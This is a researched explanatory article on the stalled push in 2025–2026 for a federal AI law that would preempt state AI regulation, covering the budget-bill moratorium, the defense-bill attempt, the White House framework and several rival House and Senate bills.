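# Why Congress stalled on a national AI framework in mid-2026

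## Federal preemption and the failed attempts of 2025

American politicians use "national AI framework" to mean a federal law that would set common rules for artificial intelligence across the country. Sponsors usually pair it with limits on state AI laws. In mid-June 2026 the United States had no such law, but states were passing their own. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among those that had put limits on AI chatbots that year. In Illinois, a bill awaiting the governor's decision would make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors. On June 4 House members from both parties released a draft framework, the Great American AI Act. It included safety rules for the largest developers and, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), a three-year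 block on state laws about the development of AI models. Leading Democrats and Republicans attacked it within days.

Twice in 2025, Republican leaders tried to use bills on other subjects to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Both times, members of their own party helped defeat the attempt.

### How preemption works

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a state law gives way when it conflicts with a valid federal one. Lawyers call this preemption. For example, a federal safety standard in the 1980s let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. A driver hurt in a 1987 Honda sued the company under local law for not fitting an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in 2000 because a duty to fit airbags would have removed a choice that federal regulators meant carmakers to have.

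Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that describes the laws it displaces, or by implication, when state law would interfere with a federal scheme. The Honda case involved implied preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) points out that the car safety statute had a preemption clause that did not expressly cover such lawsuits, but the Court still found preemption. The AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on express clauses, so much of the fighting has been over their wording.

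Drafters also have to decide how much states may still regulate. Suppose Congress required two airbags in every car. That rule would be a floor if states could still require four, and a ceiling if they could not require more than two. A moratorium instead bans states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules to replace them.

Most preemption proposals exempt laws of general applicability, meaning laws that cover AI along with everything else. A state consumer fraud law, for example, applies whether a company cheats its customers through a chatbot or in a store. In 2025, two sets of drafters worded this exemption quite differently, and one version contributed to the collapse of a deal.

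The general arguments about preemption are much older than AI. Its supporters, as Adkins and colleagues describe them, want uniform rules for companies that sell nationwide, and they expect federal agencies to have more expertise than a state legislature or a jury. Opponents value states' freedom to experiment and think state governments answer more directly to voters. They also count on state courts to compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. In the AI debate, supporters of uniform rules usually warn of a "patchwork" of fifty different sets of state rules.

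### The route through Congress

Before introducing an ordinary bill, members may publish a discussion draft and invite comment. The Great American AI Act had got only this far by mid-June 2026. A member then introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. A committee may take no action, as happens with most bills, or it may hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The House passes a bill by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but senators can delay the vote by refusing to end debate, and it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it. Both chambers must approve the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

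An AI preemption bill needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so the bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party even if every Republican voted for it.

Sponsors of contested clauses therefore try to attach them to a bill that will pass anyway. One candidate is the budget bill that Congress can take up under reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and so lets a bare Senate majority pass the bill. However, the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. According to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), any senator may object to a provision under the rule, and the presiding officer decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. Setting the rule aside takes 60 votes, the threshold that sponsors were trying to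 avoid by using reconciliation.

The other candidate is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defense policy. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as "must-pass", a common label in Washington. Few members want to be seen voting against the military, and once negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text, members accept or reject it whole, including any AI clause. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened in the defense bill. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the bill, but the 60-vote hurdle does, and a clause that enough senators strongly oppose can endanger the whole bill.

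### The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill

On May 11, 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that an amendment to remove the moratorium failed at the markup. The committee approved the package 30 to 24 along party lines. Guthrie defended the moratorium as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to a count by the Transparency Coalition, which favors state legislation (cited in The Markup, 2025).

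The clause barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its definition of an automated decision system covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, which would include ordinary credit scoring. Before the House voted, the drafters exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. They also limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to adopt were also exempt.

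Laws of general applicability survived only if the state imposed the requirement in the same way on non-AI systems that do a comparable job. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a general law against deceptive practices could pass that test. A civil law written only for AI, such as a requirement to label deepfakes in campaign ads, would fail it. Congress offered nothing in exchange; the rest of that section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million, mainly to modernize its own computer systems.

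The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and much else, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium. But the narrow margin meant that a few defectors could threaten the bill later. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that by July, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the House members who said they would not approve the final bill if it still contained the AI language.

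In the Senate, the first obstacle was procedural. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, supported a single federal rule because AI "doesn't understand state borders", but he told reporters he was unsure the House version could get through Senate procedure, Fortune (2025) reported. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, and the Byrd Rule keeps out that kind of provision. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by tying the ban to a grant. His version put new money into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service, and required states that wanted the money to pause their AI laws. The parliamentarian accepted the rewrite, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog on technology law.

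Accounts differed on how much a state would lose by refusing. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025) said it would lose only access to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the language held the program's entire $42 billion hostage, and repeated the charge in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The text Cruz brought to the floor on June 30, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports both accounts. Only a state that took some of the new $500 million would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. But if that state broke the condition, the Commerce Department could have taken back "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase not limited to the new money. The Institute for Law & AI also warned that a company might have persuaded a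 court to block a state's AI laws directly, because Cruz's wording read like an outright prohibition on enforcement and did not make the loss of grant money the only remedy.

By then state officials had organized against the moratorium. State legislators, including 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent, published a joint letter on June 3 opposing it. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, describing its effect in a letter quoted by PYMNTS as "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms. So did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary in Trump's first term. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress were both opposed as well.

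Republican senators who opposed the moratorium feared a flood of deepfakes, job losses and an intrusion on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Axios (2025) reported that some also thought their states already had useful AI laws, or worried about the broadband grants. In a floor speech, Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained that the House had proposed a blanket ban instead of a plan to deal with the technology's risks (Congressional Record, *AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, made a similar argument to lawmakers, writing that without federal rules, a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity".

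Support for the moratorium was narrower but came from influential companies and officials. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described it as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with fifty sets of rules. Supporters also argued that differing state rules would hold American firms back in competition with China.

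The outcome came to depend on Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of four Republicans who, by Andrews' count, had openly opposed the clause from the start. An amendment to strike it needed only a simple majority. Those four and the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus made 51. Without Blackburn they had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

Cruz spent the last weekend of June bargaining with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their joint amendment cut the pause on state AI laws from ten years to five and rewrote the exception for general laws. It dropped the House's test of equal treatment and listed the kinds of law it would protect, including rules on deceptive practices, child safety online, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last item mattered to Nashville's country music industry, which had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against AI copies of an artist's voice.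 But the amendment protected these laws only so far as they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Critics thought those words could undo the exemption, because a company could argue in court that a child safety law burdened its chatbot too heavily. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the lawsuits might produce a new patchwork of rules.

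Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day after making it. In a statement that Hendrix (2025) printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, and she named the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. On the floor she told colleagues that the Senate had proved it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had done so. She accepted that federal law might one day displace state law, provided that Congress passed the federal law first.

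Cruz withdrew the compromise, saying that it would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed outside interests, including China and California's governor. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) notes that he did not mention the many Republican officials who had fought him. He then suggested that the Senate strike the moratorium by voice vote, which would have kept individual positions off the record, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against removal.

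The tally overstates the opposition. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had wanted the clause removed, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if the moratorium might survive. Once Blackburn had changed sides, its supporters were going to lose and had little to gain from casting an unpopular vote. The count of 51 is probably the better guide. The Senate passed the budget bill itself by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and in a chamber that evenly split, a handful of Republicans could kill any clause that all the Democrats disliked. Trump signed the bill on July 4. Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption.

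### The defense bill that autumn

Soon after the vote, Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified two ways to revive the moratorium, through another reconciliation bill or through a compromise between the parties, which looked particularly unlikely that summer. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise chose the defense bill to carry it, though he would need votes from both parties and had no compromise to offer them.

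Scalise also started late. The House and the Senate had each passed a defense bill without a preemption clause, so he had to get one into the final text during negotiations. Nobody had published the clause or even an outline of its length and scope, MacKenzie complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigned against the move. Critics could therefore object only to the idea and the way it was being pursued, whereas in June they had been able to criticize Cruz's wording line by line.

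Trump wanted the clause and declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A coalition of technology companies lobbied for it with the support of the White House's AI chief, and Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group, paid for a six-figure advertising campaign. Democrats opposed the clause and so, according to Neenan (2025), did several Republican lawmakers and governors. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and frequent critic of large technology companies, called it terrible. Outside Congress, the opponents included state legislators, parents, faith leaders and unions, a coalition that MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited with changing the leadership's position. MacKenzie's group was part of that campaign and had reason to rate its influence highly.

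On December 2, Scalise gave up on attaching the clause to the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", though Republicans were still looking for others. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) counted it as the technology companies' second defeat of the year. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, signaled that the clause did not have enough support in the Senate. That account comes from a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Bid to Bar State AI Laws Dropped From Defense Bill*, but the numbers support it. In July the moratorium's supporters could not hold a simple majority even with a negotiated text. The defense bill needed 60 votes, including at least seven from Democrats or their independent allies, who had seen no text and stood to get no federal AI rules in return. Keeping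 the clause, which neither party fully supported, would have put a bipartisan defense bill at risk.

Republican leaders had reportedly asked Trump to hold back an executive order against state AI laws while they tried to pass preemption in Congress. He signed the order on December 11. Six days later the Senate approved the defense bill, which included a title on AI and other emerging technologies but no preemption clause.

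## The White House framework and the bills for broad preemption

In his December order, Trump told his advisers to write recommendations for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The White House published them on March 20 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Earlier White House documents on AI had mostly laid out strategy, but this one was a direct request for legislation, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The administration wanted a law by the end of the year, the law firm Proskauer reported. But the framework was four pages long and was not tied to any bill, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). Congress would have to write the wording of the law, which had been the hard part in 2025.

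### What the White House asked for

The recommendations on children come first. If minors were likely to use an AI service, the administration wanted the service to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. A parent's statement could be enough for the age check. Parents would get tools to manage privacy settings, screen time and what their children see. But the administration wanted Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" because it could lead to too many lawsuits.

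The administration said it considered training AI on copyrighted works legal, but it asked Congress to let the courts decide whether such training counts as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It suggested that Congress could let creators bargain as a group with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but said Congress should not decide when a company needs a license. The administration was more willing to consider a federal right against unauthorized AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news.

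The framework's section on speech recommends that Congress bar federal officials from pressing AI providers to ban or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, and give Americans a way to seek redress if an agency tries to do so.

The White House also opposed "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. It preferred to rely on existing agencies with expertise in their fields and on industry-led standards. The framework gives little argument for this beyond the general aim of removing barriers to innovation. The approach makes sense for AI in medicine or banking, where a regulator already exists, but a general-purpose model belongs to no one sector. The framework's only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies should be able to understand what the models can do and should plan for problems in consultation with developers. Developers would have no new duty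 to test their models for dangerous abilities or to report accidents.

The last part of the framework covers preemption. Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning, including where companies can put data centers, and could set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as policing and schools.

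If a swindler used a chatbot to write thousands of fraudulent emails, the limit on penalties for developers would let a state prosecute the swindler but not punish the chatbot's developer for the swindler's crime. Proskauer compares this limit to Section 230, the 1996 provision that stops courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. AI developers would not have full immunity, because general state laws would survive. A state might therefore argue that its ordinary consumer protection law applied to the developer, and Proskauer considers the boundaries unclear.

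The whole preemption section has much the same problem. A state might require chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line. That law would protect children, which the framework favors, but it would apply only to AI, so it may not be a law of general applicability. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI reported finding no cases that shed much light on what the term would mean for AI, and expected the answer to take years.

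The ban on state regulation of AI development is clearer and would probably cover the Illinois audit bill. If so, Congress would remove the states' rules for the most capable models without replacing them with federal ones.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Two days before the White House published its framework, Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025 because Congress had passed no federal rules of its own, and her draft was an attempt to write them. She told a Senate hearing that the president had asked her to "take a shot" at it, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), but a White House spokesperson did not directly address the proposal when asked about it.

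Blackburn built the draft largely from existing bills, some by Republicans such as Josh Hawley and others by Democrats such as Richard Durbin of Illinois and Maria Cantwell. Most of these bills had not received a markup in that Congress. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) sorts the contents under "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

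The draft would add many more duties than the White House wanted. Chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), minors could not use AI companions, and every chatbot user would have to verify their age. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in an Energy Department program that studies risks such as loss of control, and those that refused could be fined at least $1 million a day. According to the March version of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, nobody could deploy such a system before its developer had met the program's requirements.

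Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers for physical injury, lost money, a damaged reputation or psychological anguish. Some claims would fall under strict liability, so the injured person would have to show that the product was defective but not that the developer had been careless. A company that substantially modified an AI system, or intentionally misused it, would be liable for the harm as if it had built the system. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which would affect every website that hosts users' posts.

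The draft would preempt rather little, although its formal title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos." Barnes & Thornburg quotes a clause that protects laws of general applicability, including common law and the rules for particular industries. Otherwise, preemption varies by title. The titles on children's online safety and on chatbots set floors, so states could protect minors more strictly. The title on digital replicas comes closer to a ceiling, because it would displace state lawsuits over AI copies of a person's voice or face, except under older state laws and laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Barnes & Thornburg advised clients not to assume they could retire their state compliance programs.

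The December 2025 version of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline from Blackburn's office, proposed to preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In exchange, it would have required large frontier developers to write safety protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The March summary lists neither the preemption nor those duties. The December outline was therefore closer to the deal House members attempted in June, which would have replaced state safety rules with federal ones.

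Blackburn disagreed with the White House most sharply on copyright. She wanted Congress to declare that unauthorized training on copyrighted works is not fair use, while the administration believed that such training was legal and wanted Congress to leave the matter to judges. The White House also wanted to protect developers from state penalties for other people's crimes and to avoid open-ended liability, but Blackburn would have created several new ways to sue. Her proposed yearly audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias, with reports to the Federal Trade Commission, were also hard to reconcile with the administration's wish to keep government out of AI content.

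Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) nonetheless argued that the draft would accomplish much of Trump's agenda on AI. That is fair for children's safety, digital replicas and electricity prices, but much less so for preemption and liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), those two parts won the framework praise from the technology industry.

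Supporters of light regulation disliked the draft. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called it "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech" in a statement titled *Blackburn’s Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (Omaar, 2026). Blackburn answered critics with a list of supporters. By April 22, when the bill was still a discussion draft, the list included conservative leaders, child safety campaigners and advocates for artists, according to *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that again combined a duty of care with preemption and would also let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

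### The Cruz and Baumgartner bills

Two Republicans had already introduced narrower bills in September 2025. Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, *S. 2750* (2025), would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified while they tested and sold new products. A waiver could last at most ten years in total, according to *S. 2750*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. A company with a waiver would still have to obey state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, Cruz nevertheless presented the bill as the first step in a broader plan, and he and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made clear that they ultimately wanted to stop states from imposing conflicting rules. The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's own Commerce Committee the day he introduced it, and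 Legisletter showed no further action as of May 2026.

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), H.R. 5388, which would impose a five-year moratorium on "certain State laws that restrict" AI models and systems in interstate commerce. The moratorium the House had passed in May 2025 was twice as long. The bill would also give the president 30 days after enactment to deliver a federal action plan on AI. His office promised in *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025) that basic consumer protection laws would survive. In late April 2026, Legisletter's *H.R. 5388* (2026) still listed no cosponsors, and the last recorded action was the bill's assignment to a subcommittee in December 2025. Hardly anyone in Congress seemed willing to sponsor another moratorium without federal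 rules.

### The argument from a patchwork of state laws

All these proposals make a similar case for national rules, and its first premise is that complying with fifty sets of rules costs companies more than complying with one. Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, pointed to the "extraordinarily wide range and volume" of AI bills in state legislatures and concluded that the country needed a federal framework to replace the growing patchwork.

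But the number of bills is a poor measure of cost, since most bills never become law. The cost comes from complying with different laws that are in force. When states copy one another, as they largely have on frontier models, a company can often follow the strictest version everywhere. The premise is stronger for laws that differ widely, and for small companies, which must pay for legal advice out of much less revenue.

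Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) offers some evidence that the costs are real, describing businesses "investing heavily" in compliance programs for particular states. Neither the law firm nor the White House framework gives a figure, so it is hard to tell whether state laws seriously burden AI companies or are an ordinary cost of selling across the country. The framework would not eliminate the cost, because companies would still face state consumer protection laws and would have to argue over which burdens were "undue". Morgan Lewis expects many businesses to face a mixture of state and federal rules even if Congress acts.

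The second premise is that AI development is, in the White House's words, "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one large state can in effect set the rules for customers in other states who never voted for its legislators. This is a good argument for Congress to regulate how companies build models.

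The interstate argument is weaker for the use of AI. A school that grades essays with a chatbot or a landlord who screens tenants with software acts in one place, on people who live there, and states already regulate schools and landlords. The argument therefore gives little support to the White House's proposal to also limit state rules on using AI for anything that is lawful without it. Even where AI is an interstate matter, Congress could set minimum standards instead of banning state law. Hung (2026), writing in a Georgetown law journal, argues that the 2025 moratorium also went beyond uniformity, because it would have blocked even a state rule identical to every other state's.

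Cruz argued for "a light-touch regulatory approach" to speed up American development and keep China from becoming the world leader in AI, according to R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. The White House similarly wanted Congress to stop states from acting against the national strategy for "global AI dominance".

Most members of both parties want the United States to stay ahead in AI. That goal favors light rules at any level of government, but federal rules can be strict too. Blackburn also cited the race with foreign adversaries, and Omaar objected that Blackburn's draft would constrain innovation. If a strict federal law delayed a model by six months, it would help Chinese companies as much as a state law that caused the same delay. Supporters of preemption would need to show that state laws are slowing American developers, but the White House framework names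 no model that a state law has delayed.

I think the interstate argument is the strongest of the three, at least for frontier models. But it supports a federal law on how developers build and test those models, which the White House had not proposed.

### Why Democrats held back

Any such law needed Democratic votes in the Senate. House Republican leaders called the framework a "critical step" and promised to work with Democrats, but Congress responded largely along party lines, according to Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy?*. On the day the White House published the framework, a group of House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect states' power to regulate AI.

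One of its sponsors, Don Beyer of Virginia, accused the White House of trying "to kill state AI laws without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". He argued that states had to keep their powers until federal law made AI safe. Ted Lieu of California objected to Trump's use of an executive order and said making a national framework was Congress's job. Both statements appear in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Beyer's charge is somewhat too broad, since the White House did propose protections for children. But it is accurate for frontier models, because Democrats would have given up state safety rules without getting any federal duties for developers in return.

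Democrats may also have had a tactical reason to wait. The law firm Morgan Lewis predicted in March that their willingness to negotiate would depend on the outlook for the November midterm elections. A party that expects to win control of a chamber can hope to write a bill it likes better the following year. This was a forecast, however, and the public objections from Beyer and Lieu were about the substance of the plan and the president's authority.

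A crowded calendar made it easy for Congress to delay. By April 13, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) reported "long odds" for a federal standard that year, with the Iran war and government funding competing for Congress's time before the midterms. Some Democrats kept negotiating. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on the draft that became the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

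By June 10 the White House was offering more in exchange for preemption. It was negotiating over the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and a federal age verification requirement, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Blackburn had put both bills in her draft three months earlier. Free speech groups objected to the trade.

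## Federal bills not built around preemption

Five weeks before the June draft came out, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, signed on to the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which avoided the fight over state laws. The bill's lead sponsor was Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had objected to Trump's executive order. Lieu said the bill was "not designed to be controversial" and that he wanted to get something done that term, according to CNBC's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Yet it was still in committee in mid-June, as were three narrower bills, on testing advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and writing voluntary standards.

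### The American Leadership in AI Act

In February 2024, House leaders from both parties set up an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. Obernolte chaired it and Lieu was co-chair. The members consulted more than 100 experts, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Their report later that year had 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 14 areas, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) notes that the report favored handling risks sector by sector, much as the White House framework would in 2026.

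The two men turned the recommendations into a bill by combining more than 20 proposals, many of which other members had already introduced. Several subtitles keep the names of those earlier bills. The subtitle on AI fraud shares its name with a bill by Lieu and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican. The one on small businesses shares its name with a bill by Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, and the one on sexual deepfakes with a bill by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat.

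The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) mostly covers research, guidance and education. Title I would establish CAISI in law for six years and authorize $10 million for it in 2027, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. CAISI would evaluate AI models and work with companies on voluntary standards, but it would get no new enforcement powers and could not make a company share data. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would write voluntary guidance on topics such as documenting training data and testing models for flaws.

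Title II, which covers research, would create a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to shared computing power and data, along with prize competitions and grants for studying generative AI in health care. An Energy Department research program could receive $300 million a year through 2032, thirty times CAISI's authorization for 2027.

Title III would bind federal agencies. NIST would set minimum requirements for AI systems that agencies use, or that contractors operate for them, except in national security systems. Each agency head would have 45 days to name a chief AI officer, who would have to identify uses of AI that the agency should avoid. For private companies, NIST would only convene experts to consider a voluntary system for tracking AI security and safety incidents.

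Title IV would create a Labor Department research hub to study AI's effect on jobs and have NIST produce optional guidance for small businesses. Title VI would fund AI scholarships and school curriculums. It would also give employers a tax credit for half the cost of workers' cybersecurity education, up to $5,000 per employee.

The main rules for private individuals and companies are in Title V. A person depicted in a realistic sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it without consent in order to share it. The victim could claim $150,000 without proving a financial loss, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. People who used AI to commit mail or wire fraud would face fines of up to $1 million, though the maximum prison term would generally stay at 20 years. Employers could not punish workers for reporting dangers from AI, a rule that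 Lieu and Obernolte took almost word for word from an earlier whistleblower bill.

That last rule would be the most important new duty for frontier developers. H.R. 8516 would not require them to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report an accident. Even so, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against preemption in the defense bill, welcomed H.R. 8516. The group's president called it "a thoughtful proposal for accelerating American innovation", according to MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*.

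Obernolte sponsored both H.R. 8516 and the June draft, but the two bills would affect state law differently. H.R. 8516 contains no general preemption of state AI laws. Its table of contents lists no such section, and CNBC reported that the bill avoids the question. In the part on sexual deepfakes, a clause headed "No preemption" would let states enforce their own laws if those laws protect victims at least as well as the federal one does.

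The section on CAISI includes one small limit on the states. If a company shared information with CAISI under the program, no federal, state or local agency could use that information to regulate the company. Presumably the drafters wanted companies to cooperate without fear of giving evidence to a regulator. But the section leaves existing reporting requirements in place, so a state could still demand the information under its own law.

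Because the bill was broad, many House committees had jurisdiction over parts of it. According to the U.S. Congress record, the House referred it first to the Science, Space and Technology Committee, and also to Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means.

### Three narrower bills

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory testing for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, and every developer of such a system would have to take part. If the department asked, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human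 control, deceive its operators or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary.

Marsha Blackburn later put much the same program in her draft, with the same daily fines and ban on release for developers that refused to cooperate. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal left the decision about dangerous models for later, requiring the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

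Hawley's S. 2938 has no preemption clause, but it still stalled. In late June 2026, Legisletter's page on the bill showed no action since September 29, 2025, when he introduced it and the Senate referred it to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, in May 2025. Hawley, Blackburn and three Democrats joined him, and Obernolte sponsored the House version. The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting or harassing a worker for reporting an AI security flaw or an "AI violation" to a regulator, to Congress or to a supervisor.

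The definition of a violation matters because so few federal laws deal with AI. If an engineer warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the company did nothing, the company might not have broken any federal law. Grassley's bill would still protect the engineer, because it also covers a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The June draft's whistleblower clause covers only violations of federal law.

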